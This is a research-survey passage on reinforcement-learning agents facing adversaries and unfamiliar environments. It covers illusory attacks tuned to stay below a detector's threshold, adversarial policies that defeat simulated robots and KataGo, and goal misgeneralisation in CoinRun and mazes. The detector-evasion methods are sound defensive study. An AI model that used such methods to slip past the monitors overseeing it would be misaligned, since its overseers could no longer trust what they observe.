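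The bound limits how often a detector can catch attacks. Suppose the victim can tolerate false alarms in 3 percent of ordinary episodes. If ε is 0.1 (with natural logarithms), no detector can flag more than about 17 percent of attacked episodes. If ε is zero, any detector flags attacked episodes exactly as often as ordinary ones. These limits apply to a single episode. Divergences add up over independent episodes, so if the victim can compare fifty attacked episodes with its training data, at ε = 0.1 the total divergence is 5 and the limit on detection rises above 99 percent.

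The order of p and q also matters. The earlier divergence bound for adversarial layouts put the adversary's distribution first, so a single impossible layout made the divergence infinite. Franzmeyer and colleagues put the ordinary distribution first, following a 1998 theory of hidden messages. With this order, the divergence is large if the adversary prevents ordinary records from occurring, but it can stay small if the adversary produces some impossible ones. An adversary that behaves normally in 90.5 percent of episodes and shows something impossible in the other 9.5 percent has a divergence of only 0.1. An ε-illusory attack can therefore leave the support of the training distribution unless ε is zero.

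### A game with one decision

A one-step example in the same paper shows how a perfect attack can do damage. An episode starts in the left state with probability 1/3 and in the right state with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and makes one choice, left or right, which should match it. The returns in the paper imply a reward of 2 for a correct choice in the left state, 1/2 for a correct choice in the right state, and nothing for a wrong choice. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is

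(1/3) · 2 + (2/3) · (1/2) = 1.

An adversary with no limit always shows the wrong state, so the victim always chooses wrongly and its return is 0. But the victim now observes the left state in two thirds of episodes instead of the expected one third, and it could notice this after enough episodes.

The perfect illusory attack keeps these proportions as they were. When the true state is left, the adversary always shows right. When the true state is right, it shows left half of the time and tells the truth the other half. The victim then observes the left state with probability (2/3) · (1/2) = 1/3, as in training. It chooses correctly only when the state is right and the adversary tells the truth, so its return is

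(2/3) · (1/2) · (1/2) = 1/6.

Remaining undetectable therefore reduces the damage the adversary can do by 1/6. The adversary always misreports the rare state, where a false observation lowers the victim's reward by 2, but it must report the common state truthfully often enough to keep the frequency of each observation unchanged. In experiments with attacks trained for different values of ε, the measured divergence stayed within the limit, and looser limits led to more damage.

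### Training the attack

Longer tasks require a learned attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a method called dual ascent, which turns the limit on the divergence into a price λ. The adversary minimises

E[R] + λ(D − ε),

where R is the victim's return and D the divergence. After each update to the adversary, the method adjusts the price:

λ ← max(λ + α(D − ε), 0),

where α is a step size. If the attack is too easy to detect, λ rises and the adversary has to be more careful. If there is room to spare, λ falls.

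The exact divergence is hard to compute because it requires considering every sequence of true states that could have led to the victim's record, so the experimenters derive an upper estimate from samples. For the simulated robots, they use a simpler penalty: the squared distance between the observation the adversary shows and the one that would physically follow from the previous false observation and the victim's last action. This makes the adversary show movements that look physically plausible.

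The simpler penalty differs from the divergence in the definition. The physics in these simulators is deterministic, so any departure from the predicted observation, however small, is impossible in training. If an attack departs from the prediction in every episode, the exact divergence is infinite. The squared penalty is small for small departures, which is reasonable against a detector with limited precision, but it does not keep the attack inside the training distribution.

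The perfect attack needs no training in these tasks. In CartPole, the victim moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. If the real pole starts with a slight lean to the left, the adversary shows it leaning to the right by the same amount, which is an equally likely starting position. From then on, the adversary shows the victim a simulation that starts from this mirror image and responds to the victim's actions. The victim keeps the simulated pole up, but the real pole falls because the real cart receives commands meant for the simulated one.

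The adversary has to know the physics of the task and control the sensors completely. Even then, the episode ends when the real pole falls, while the simulated one is still standing. This would never happen in training, so it is a clue to the attack, though the definition leaves it out. The victim could notice it only after failing.

### What detectors and people noticed

The experimenters gave the victim a detector that learns the dynamics of ordinary episodes and scores how far each new observation is from its prediction. The detector flags an episode if the sum of these scores exceeds a threshold, which gives false alarms in about 3 percent of ordinary episodes. The table shows the victim's average return, with the percentage of episodes flagged in brackets. Pendulum is another balancing task, and in Hopper and HalfCheetah a simulated robot has to move forward. The state-adversarial and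 ε-illusory attacks both have a distance budget of 0.2, and the perfect attack has none.

| Task | No attack | State-adversarial attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2) | −1,387 (100) | −980 (3.6) | −1,205 (3.0) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2) | 9 (100) | 11 (3.7) | 30 (3.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1) | −1,644 (100) | −241 (0) | 6 (2.9) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8) | −762 (95.6) | −261 (1.6) | 679 (3.1) |

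The state-adversarial attack does the most damage in every task, but the detector nearly always flags it. The ε-illusory attack does somewhat less damage and is almost never flagged. The perfect attack is much weaker in Hopper, apparently because acting on mirrored observations matters less there.

The experimenters tuned each ε-illusory attack to the sensitivity of this detector, so a different detector might still catch attacks that this one rarely flags. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes, although it raised false alarms in 3.1 percent of ordinary ones. The evaluation used 200 episodes for each of five random seeds, so one would expect about 31 alarms even without an attack. The absence of any alarms suggests that the attacked episodes were too regular, and a second detector could test for that regularity.

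In CartPole, with a smaller budget of 0.05, the size of a change was a poor guide to how much harm it did or how easily it was detected. An attack carried over from image classification left the victim's return at 485 out of 500, but the detector flagged 87 percent of its episodes. A state-adversarial attack with the same budget reduced the return to 9, and the detector flagged 81 percent of episodes. An ε-illusory attack reduced the return to 13, and the detector flagged only 1.5 percent.

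Franzmeyer and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Ezgi Korkmaz, who measures a change by its effect on the activations inside the policy's network but considers each state separately. Consistency over time matters more for a victim that remembers earlier observations.

The experimenters also showed short videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate students. The students first watched an ordinary episode, then had to say whether each later video showed the same system. They called 81 percent of the state-adversarial videos suspicious, compared with 32 percent of the ε-illusory ones and 34 percent of the ordinary ones. The students could therefore recognise the older state-adversarial attacks, but there is no sign that they could recognise the ε-illusory ones.

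The students' judgments are weaker evidence than the detector results. The students had very little information, since the CartPole videos were only ten frames long, and they wrongly suspected a third of the ordinary videos. With ten participants, the test could also have missed a moderate difference between illusory and ordinary videos. For the Pendulum videos, the experimenters trained the attack with an extra penalty on large departures from physics.

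### A mistake of the policy or a fault of the sensors

A person can still see the ball in a Pong frame with a faint pattern over it and would move the paddle to the right place. The altered frame contains the information a good player needs, so the agent's wrong move is an error in its policy.

The perfect illusory attack removes that information. The following table extends the one-step example to two other policies, using the same rewards.

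| Victim's policy | No attack | Always the wrong state | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Always choose left | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Choose the opposite of the observation | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |

Measured by regret, the trusting victim fails badly under the perfect attack. It earns 1/6, while the best policy for that environment earns 5/6, so its regret is 2/3. But the policy that earns 5/6 would earn nothing in the ordinary environment, and the victim cannot work out which policy to use from its observations, because the two environments look exactly the same to it.

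The victim can only consider how likely an attack is beforehand. Trusting the observation earns more reward on average than always choosing left if the chance of a perfect illusory attack is below 40 percent. On this view, a victim that trusts its sensors under those conditions has the right policy and loses because the sensor readings are false.

A designer who wants a guarantee might disagree, because a policy that ignores the observation earns 2/3 whatever the adversary does. No policy can guarantee more, since an adversary could make the observations worthless by showing states at random in their usual proportions. By this standard, trusting the sensor is a mistake. But a policy that ignores the sensor gets no benefit from it, and gives up a third of the return in every ordinary episode.

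Whether the perfect attack leaves the training distribution depends on whether the true states are included. The victim's observations and actions alone have exactly the same distribution as in training. A trajectory that also includes the true states is outside the training distribution, because in training the observation always matched the state. Someone watching the real cart would see the problem within seconds.

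A better detector that uses the same record cannot help against a perfect attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the hardware and the channels that carry the observations, in addition to improving detectors. Information that the adversary doesn't control would also help. Their model assumes that the victim cannot see its true rewards after training. If it could, it would easily notice the one-step attack, because a choice that matches the observation is always rewarded in training but is rewarded in only one episode out of three under the perfect attack.

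## Is an opponent who plays by the rules in or out of distribution?

An adversary who takes part in a game can influence what the victim observes without tampering with its sensors. If a goalkeeper lies down, the kicker correctly observes a goalkeeper on the ground. An opponent trained to exploit one particular victim may play in a way that the victim's training opponents never did, and so take the victim outside its training distribution, even though the rules, physics and starting positions are the same as in training.

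### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that such opponents exist in games between simulated robots. Each step of a two-player game depends on both players' actions. If a is the adversary's action and b the victim's, the next state s′ has the probability P(s′|s, a, b). Once the victim's policy π stops changing, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment, with the transition function

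P_adv(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b).

Because the victim's policy is frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which it can learn to solve by trial and error. It receives a positive reward for winning a game and a negative one for losing or drawing. It needs to play many games against the victim but doesn't need access to the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop training it.

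Other researchers had trained the victim policies through self-play, in which each agent learns by playing against older versions of its opponent. The victims trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, and the adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as many.

In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line that a humanoid blocker defends. A normal blocker stops the runner in 47 percent of games. The adversarial blocker stops it in 86 percent but never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

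In Sumo Humans, a player loses by falling, so the adversary can't use this trick and kneels in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than the best normal opponents.

To test whether the runner falls because of what it observes, the experimenters replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. This "masked" runner beat the adversary in 99 percent of games, so the adversary wins by affecting the runner's observations rather than by getting in its way. Masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent.

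The masked runner also shows that the normal runner's losses are mistakes. The same network wins 14 percent of games against the adversary when it can see the blocker's position and 99 percent when it can't. So a much better policy was available, and the normal runner's regret is at least 85 percentage points.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their observations. They compared humanoid sumo, where the opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, with sumo between four-legged robots, where they make up 15. The adversary did much worse in the four-legged version. This fits the geometric argument about high dimensions, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and two body types are too few to separate the explanations.

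### Natural, unfamiliar and optimised opponents

Gleave (2020) later summarized this work in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, describing the adversarial observations as lying "on the manifold of naturally occurring data". The original paper reports that the adversary pushes the activations of the victim's network off-distribution. The two descriptions are compatible because they use different reference distributions. The first covers everything the game's physics can produce, and the second covers the network's activations in games against a normal opponent.

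The table compares the opponents in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Activations in the runner's network | Wins against the runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | familiar | 47% | 78% |
| Random actions | very unlikely | under 1% | not given |
| Motionless | not given | under 1% | not given |
| Adversarial | least likely | 86% | 1% |

The attack is physically realistic, so it cannot produce observations that are impossible in the game, such as the second ball in the doctored Pong frame. The observations it does produce may still be rare. For example, the simulator allows a blocker to lie on its back with its legs in the air, but a trained blocker may never do so.

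The activation test measures how unusual the games are for the victim. The experimenters fitted a probability model to the activations recorded in games against one normal opponent, then calculated how likely the activations from other games were under this model. Activations were least likely in games against the adversary, but only slightly more likely in games against a random opponent. In Sumo Humans, even two other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's, so the test doesn't distinguish competent opponents from helpless ones.

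It also can't show that unusual activations cause the falls. The runner's network receives the positions and speeds of its own joints, so its activations will probably look unusual whenever it falls, whatever the cause. The model covers games against only one opponent, but the runner trained against many older versions of its opponent. Early versions probably fell over constantly, so the runner may have seen plenty of blockers on the ground.

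The random and motionless opponents test whether unfamiliar behaviour alone is enough to beat a victim. It was not enough in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, where these opponents won less than 1 percent of games. They won 30 to 50 percent in Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, but the goalkeeper wins if the kicker misses, so these wins may reflect poor shooting rather than confusion about a strange goalkeeper. The random opponent is also a weaker test if the victims met flailing opponents early in training, because its behaviour would then be less unfamiliar to them.

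The masked runner is further evidence that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. It sees a blocker frozen in its starting pose for the entire game, which would hardly ever happen in training, yet it wins almost every game against the adversary. The victim tolerates many unusual inputs but fails on those that an adversary has optimised, much as the Pong agent coped with random speckle but not with a much fainter calculated pattern.

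The failure may still require unfamiliar behavior from the opponent. If the runner's training opponents had often collapsed this way, training would probably have corrected the weakness. The experimenters tested something close to this by retraining the runner for another 20 million timesteps against a mix of the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87 percent to about 10 percent, while the normal blocker's rose from 48 to 57 percent. A runner retrained against the adversary alone lost its ability to play against the normal blocker.

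They then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the original runner. They too lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. The retrained runners had already trained against a blocker on the ground, so unfamiliarity with that posture can't explain their losses. The particular way the new adversaries lay there may still have been new to them.

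### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated runners were not especially strong players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) applied the same attack to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. Each position the search adds counts as a visit. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses every human once it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

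The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When planning moves, they used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first successful adversary makes KataGo pass too early. It secures one corner and leaves stray stones in the area that KataGo controls. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used in the experiment, KataGo gets no points for the area containing the stray stones. Human players would usually agree to remove those stones, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules and the experimenters had configured it to use them. Without search, it passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, with one move left in the game, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by about 86.

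Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's predictions were so wrong because these games differ greatly from its self-play games. Their tests with simpler opponents provide some support for this. An opponent that played random legal moves won every game against an earlier KataGo network that played without search. When they stopped the network from passing early, the random opponent no longer won. Unfamiliar play was therefore enough to make the network pass too early, unlike in You Shall Not Pass, where it was not enough to cause the failure. The strongest network was harder to beat this way, and both networks resisted the simple opponents well with at least four visits per move.

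With early passing blocked, further training produced a second adversary, which wins by a different strategy.

1. It places a small group of stones that appears to be lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up into a closed loop.
2. Over many moves, often more than a hundred, it surrounds the loop from outside.
3. It captures the loop before KataGo defends it, which decides the game.

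KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the loop until move 189 with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found.

The table shows how often this "cyclic" adversary beat KataGo without the block on early passing. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

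| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The experimenters also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made the losing move with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. The search relies on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches, so it can repeat the network's mistake many times.

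Training the cyclic adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, compared with 0.13 percent for the passing adversary. But when the public could play against the cyclic adversary on an online server, it ranked at about the level of a novice.

### A strategy that people can learn

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the cyclic strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other Go programs.

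A person can't reproduce a precisely calculated pattern like the ones that fool Atari agents, so Pelrine's wins show that KataGo fails in a family of positions that an opponent can reach by many different sequences of moves. The adversary itself transferred less well to other superhuman programs. Without retraining, it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

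Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the mistake inside KataGo's network. They took positions containing a loop and changed one or two stones to break it, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Activations also differed strongly in a few of the 256 channels in layer 26, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out.

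Unlike the activation test on the robots, this test does not measure how unfamiliar a position is. But both boards in a pair come from the same strange game, so a general effect of strangeness should be similar for both. The different evaluations therefore point to the loop as the problem. The experimenters caution that the mistake may originate elsewhere in the network and only show up most clearly in those channels.

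### Legal positions that self-play almost never reaches

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge loop-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. The adversary produces them in game after game. Whether these groups are inside the training distribution depends on which of the earlier definitions one uses.

The attacked games are inside the training distribution by the configuration definition, because they start from an empty 19 × 19 board under rules used in KataGo's training. However, one could also count the opponent's policy as part of the configuration. Every opponent other than KataGo itself would then be outside the distribution, including the human professionals it beats easily, because KataGo learned through self-play.

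The observation definition isn't useful if we use it to compare exact boards, because almost every board from the middle of a game is new to KataGo, even against an ordinary opponent. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, and KataGo's strongest network learned from about 57 million self-play games. We have to compare features instead, and a large loop under attack is an unusual feature. The experimenters identified this feature only after seeing KataGo fail, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the tests with broken loops and Pelrine's wins are independent evidence that it matters.

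States also need to be described coarsely, for example as "a large loop that the opponent is about to capture". Legal moves can reach such states, but whether they are on-policy depends on who KataGo is playing. KataGo rarely visits them against itself but does so in most games against the adversary, so they are off-policy if self-play is the reference.

KataGo chooses all its own moves in these games. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an attack by Lan and colleagues (2022), which adds two stones to the board. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, so in that attack its input implies that it has just chosen a seemingly poor move. The resulting board may be legal, but KataGo would be unlikely to reach it through its own moves.

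By the trajectory definition, the attacked games are far outside the distribution of games the finished KataGo plays against itself, because the density ratios of the adversary's moves multiply. The adversary makes about 95 moves by move 189. If each were only twice as likely under its own policy as under KataGo's, their combined ratio would be 2⁹⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁸. But a human professional with a distinctive style could have a similarly large ratio and would still lose to KataGo.

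It would help most to know how often loops like these arise in self-play. At a rate of one game in a million, they would have appeared in about 57 of KataGo's training games, so they would resemble the warehouse robot's pocket, a rare trap inside the distribution. At one in a billion, they would probably have appeared in none and would, in practice, be outside it. The description "very rare" fits both rates, so it doesn't settle the question. The answer also depends on the version of KataGo, because its developers have deliberately added such positions to its training since December 2022.

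Loops are rare in self-play, but this does not protect KataGo, because an opponent who knows the strategy can set one up in almost any game. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Publishing the strategy changed which positions KataGo was likely to face, even though the rules of Go stayed the same.

### Better-informed opponents and neutral bystanders

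How much an adversary knows about its victim is separate from how unusual its play is. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries in simulated football that were trained with access to the activations of the victim's network during play. They did as well after 5 million timesteps as adversaries without this access did after 50 million. Both kinds had the same legal actions, so the effort needed to find a weakness is a poor guide to how far the weakness lies from the training distribution.

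The adversary doesn't have to be the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders to disrupt other agents' tasks. The bystanders were units belonging to neither side of a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, and other cars on the road in a driving simulator.

The attacker in this threat model doesn't know the victims' rewards and sees only part of what happens. It therefore rewards the bystanders for damage to the victims and delays to their task. The experimenters use the outcomes of whole episodes to train a network that estimates the reward at each step from what the bystanders can observe.

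The victims' success rate fell from at least 95 percent to at most 10 percent on four StarCraft maps. In the driving tasks, it fell from 100 to 12 percent on a highway and from 72 to 28 percent at an intersection.

These results are harder to interpret than those for the robots or KataGo, because the main comparison is between trained bystanders and no attack, and doesn't include bystanders that move at random or stand still. Victims that had never shared a map with neutral units might do badly around any of them. Peng and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier attack on teams of cooperating agents, where the failures might have come just from losing a teammate's help. They found that making one team member act at random could by itself greatly increase the failure rate.

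Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable. Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one player's gain is the other's loss because an adversary can exploit even the best policy in a collaborative task such as driving. The highway attack used three adversarial cars, and three cars side by side could block a three-lane road for any driver. The attack was tested without an equivalent of the masked runner, so the drop in the drivers' success rate doesn't show that they made mistakes.

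## What counts as a failure once the environment has left the training distribution?

A warehouse robot may never reach the packing station on an unfamiliar floor because its policy is poor, because the floor has no route to the station, or because its training did not specify what it should do on such a floor. The return is equally low in all three cases. On floors from the generator used in training, a tester can usually dismiss the last two explanations, because the generator discards layouts without a route and the training rewards cover every layout it makes. On other floors, the tester has to rule them out before blaming the policy.

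### An open maze and a sealed one

Regret, which MADRID used to find weaknesses in simulated football, deals with environments that no policy could handle. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it as

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the environment configuration, V is the expected return, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′.

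Suppose a simulated mouse earns one point for reaching a piece of cheese. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point earned after t steps counts for 0.99ᵗ. A tester puts the mouse into two mazes larger than any it trained on. In one, the shortest path to the cheese takes 20 steps, and in the other, walls surround the cheese on all sides. The mouse does not reach the cheese in either maze.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
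|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that searches for the lowest return could pick either maze, while one that searches for the highest regret would pick the open one. Regret also measures partial failures. For example, a mouse that takes 60 steps in the open maze has a return of 0.55 and a regret of 0.27.

Some of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for testing had no solution, so even an ideal agent could not have averaged a perfect score. They used the scores of agents trained only on the kind of maze being tested as a guide to what was achievable.

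The best possible return is the hardest part of the formula to calculate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute it exactly with a graph algorithm, but few tasks allow this. They also tried a general estimate, the highest return that any run had achieved in the same maze during training. It worked poorly in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests, because runs rarely achieved a high return by chance when chests were scarce. The estimate for a hard maze can then be similar to the estimate for a sealed one. If a tester compares the agent with a second policy and that policy succeeds, the agent could have done better, but a better return may still be possible if the second policy fails.

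The formula also assumes that the agent can see the whole configuration. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. The best policy for each maze opens the correct door at once, but no single policy can do so in both. A mouse that picks a door at random has a regret of about one half in each maze, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. The victim of the perfect illusory attack was in the same position. The fair comparison in such cases is with the best policy that has only the agent's information. (The same irreducible regret can stall training methods that seek out high-regret levels, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.)

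### A stated set of environments

Regret measures how badly an agent did in a given environment, but it doesn't settle which environments the agent ought to handle. In the theory of robust decision processes, the designers have to state this in advance. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a decision process whose transition function P is unknown, except that it belongs to an uncertainty set U. An imaginary opponent called nature picks the member of the set that is worst for the agent. The agent's score is therefore

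min R(π, P) over all P in U,

where R is the expected return, and the robust policy is the one with the highest score.

The set has no probabilities attached, so a failure in any of its environments counts in full, whether or not training could have produced that environment. The same applies to layouts. If the seller of the warehouse robot promises that it can handle floors of up to 30 × 30 cells, a failure on a 30 × 30 floor breaks that promise, even though the generator never made a floor that size. The seller has to show that the set contains the customer's warehouse, but no longer has to show that the training distribution resembles it.

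An example based on lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows what happens when the set is too small or too large. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, while action B leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. The agent gets one point in the good state and none in the bad state, then chooses again. The table shows how often the robust policy reaches the good state.

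| Uncertainty set for p | Robust policy | Guaranteed rate | Rate if p is 0.8 | Rate if p is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Always A | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| 0 to 1 | A or B by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The narrow set gives a better policy if p is between 0.6 and 0.9, but its guarantee of 60 percent fails if p is 0.1. The wide set gives a guarantee that always holds, but its policy earns three eighths less reward than it could have when p is 0.8. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off in other fields. An overly large set can lead power system planners to build unneeded infrastructure, and an overly small one may leave out what actually happens.

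The shape of the set matters as well as its size. In this example, a single probability governs both actions. If nature could choose a separate probability for each action, anywhere from 0 to 1, it would make both actions lead to the bad state, and every policy would score zero. Researchers call a set "rectangular" if it allows nature to choose separately. Rectangularity keeps the worst case computable, but *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) points out that the resulting policies are very conservative, especially when the set is large.

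Designers also have to specify whether the dynamics may change during an episode. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of a controller that must stabilise aircraft of different shapes and masses. An aircraft does not change shape in mid-flight, so a guarantee against dynamics that change at every step covers cases that can't occur. They argue that most applications need robustness only to dynamics that stay fixed throughout an episode. This kind of robustness is harder to compute in general, although the two problems have the same solution if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the agent's policy depends only on the current state.

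One way to justify a set is to estimate it from data, though the set then covers only the conditions in which the data were collected. Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels slip in 20 of 100 test turns on a dry floor. A 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of slipping runs from about 12 to 28 percent, which is a defensible set for that floor when dry, but it doesn't cover the same floor when wet.

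If the set contains an environment that no policy can solve, such as the sealed maze, every policy gets the same worst-case return. The designers then have to remove that environment or use worst-case regret instead of worst-case return.

### When the coin moves

We can use regret and uncertainty sets only if we know what the agent should be doing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study cases in which training does not make this clear. They define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

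Langosco and colleagues' main example uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without touching enemies or obstacles. The only reward is for collecting the coin, which also ends the level. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

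*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeats the experiment and gives exact rates. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 altered levels. A simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often on the way. Skill at avoiding obstacles could account for the difference, so the agent's higher rate does not establish partial success. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

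Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, since either habit would have worked in training. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the network's estimate of future reward was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. A single failure was therefore compatible with several goals, and two parts of the same agent had learned different goals.

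An agent that fails in a new environment may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be incompetent. One way to distinguish these cases is to calculate the probability that the agent's trajectory came from a policy pursuing some goal rather than from an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. In a small grid world, this probability was over 99.9 percent for an agent that ran to the goal's old location and about 7 percent for one that wandered at random after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

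### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

The agent became much less likely to run past the coin when the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that mazes needed more variety. A mouse trained with the cheese somewhere in a region around one corner kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

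Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training needed a share of about 1 percent when the wrong goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, and about 10 percent when it was a corner of the maze.

They also prove that rare examples may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of the mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others. Its average loss is at most 0.01, so training can stop. If the cheese is away from the corner in every deployment maze, the same mouse can lose almost all of the possible return.

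Under the configuration definition, a maze with displaced cheese is inside the training distribution if it has any chance of appearing in training. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur both inside and outside the distribution. If training includes no such mazes, the mouse gets no evidence that the corner is the wrong goal, and if they make up 1 percent of training, it gets some evidence but may still learn the wrong goal.

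### Did the agent fail, or did its training?

There is a good case that the CoinRun agent failed. The reward function was correct, since only the coin ever earned a reward, and a better policy was available. Armstrong and colleagues, testing their own company's proprietary method, produced an agent that collected the coin in 71.70 percent of the altered levels. The standard agent's regret, measured in coins collected, was therefore at least 12 percentage points. Langosco and colleagues add that a capable agent with the wrong goal may do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach very bad states.

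The argument against blaming the agent is that its training did not determine the goal. Collecting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so more training on those levels could not have taught the agent which one was intended. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the agent's behaviour depends on the inductive biases of its network and learning algorithm.

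Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues strengthens this argument because neither choice was obviously correct. They trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Those choices were failures if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but successes if they wanted it to reach yellow things. Calculating regret can't settle which, because someone must first choose a reward function for the new maze.

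The method of Armstrong and colleagues also illustrates the ambiguity. It used the original rewards and unrewarded images from the altered levels to construct two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person only had to choose between them, and the agent then trained on the altered levels using its own estimate of the reward.

The experiments with randomly placed coins favour the second reading of the original result, since the same learning algorithm usually learned the right goal once its training levels distinguished that goal from the wrong one. That reading is much weaker for a mouse that runs to the corner even after training with the cheese moved away from the corner in 1 percent of its mazes. The rewards there did identify the correct goal, but ordinary training failed to make use of them. Either agent would be unfit for the job its buyer wanted done,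 but the remedies differ. The CoinRun designers needed different levels, while the mouse's designers already had the right kind of maze and needed more of them or a better training method.

### Unfamiliar situations that are harmless

An agent that stops or calls a person whenever a detector fires doesn't need to know what to do in an unfamiliar situation. But this helps only if the detector fires mainly in dangerous situations and early enough to prevent harm. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested both conditions with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target.

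The researchers trained the arm under fixed conditions, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 episodes for each change. They called an episode critical if the box fell onto the floor or the table from more than 10 cm. To find out which falls were preventable, they reran each critical episode repeatedly, freezing the arm earlier each time until the box no longer fell.

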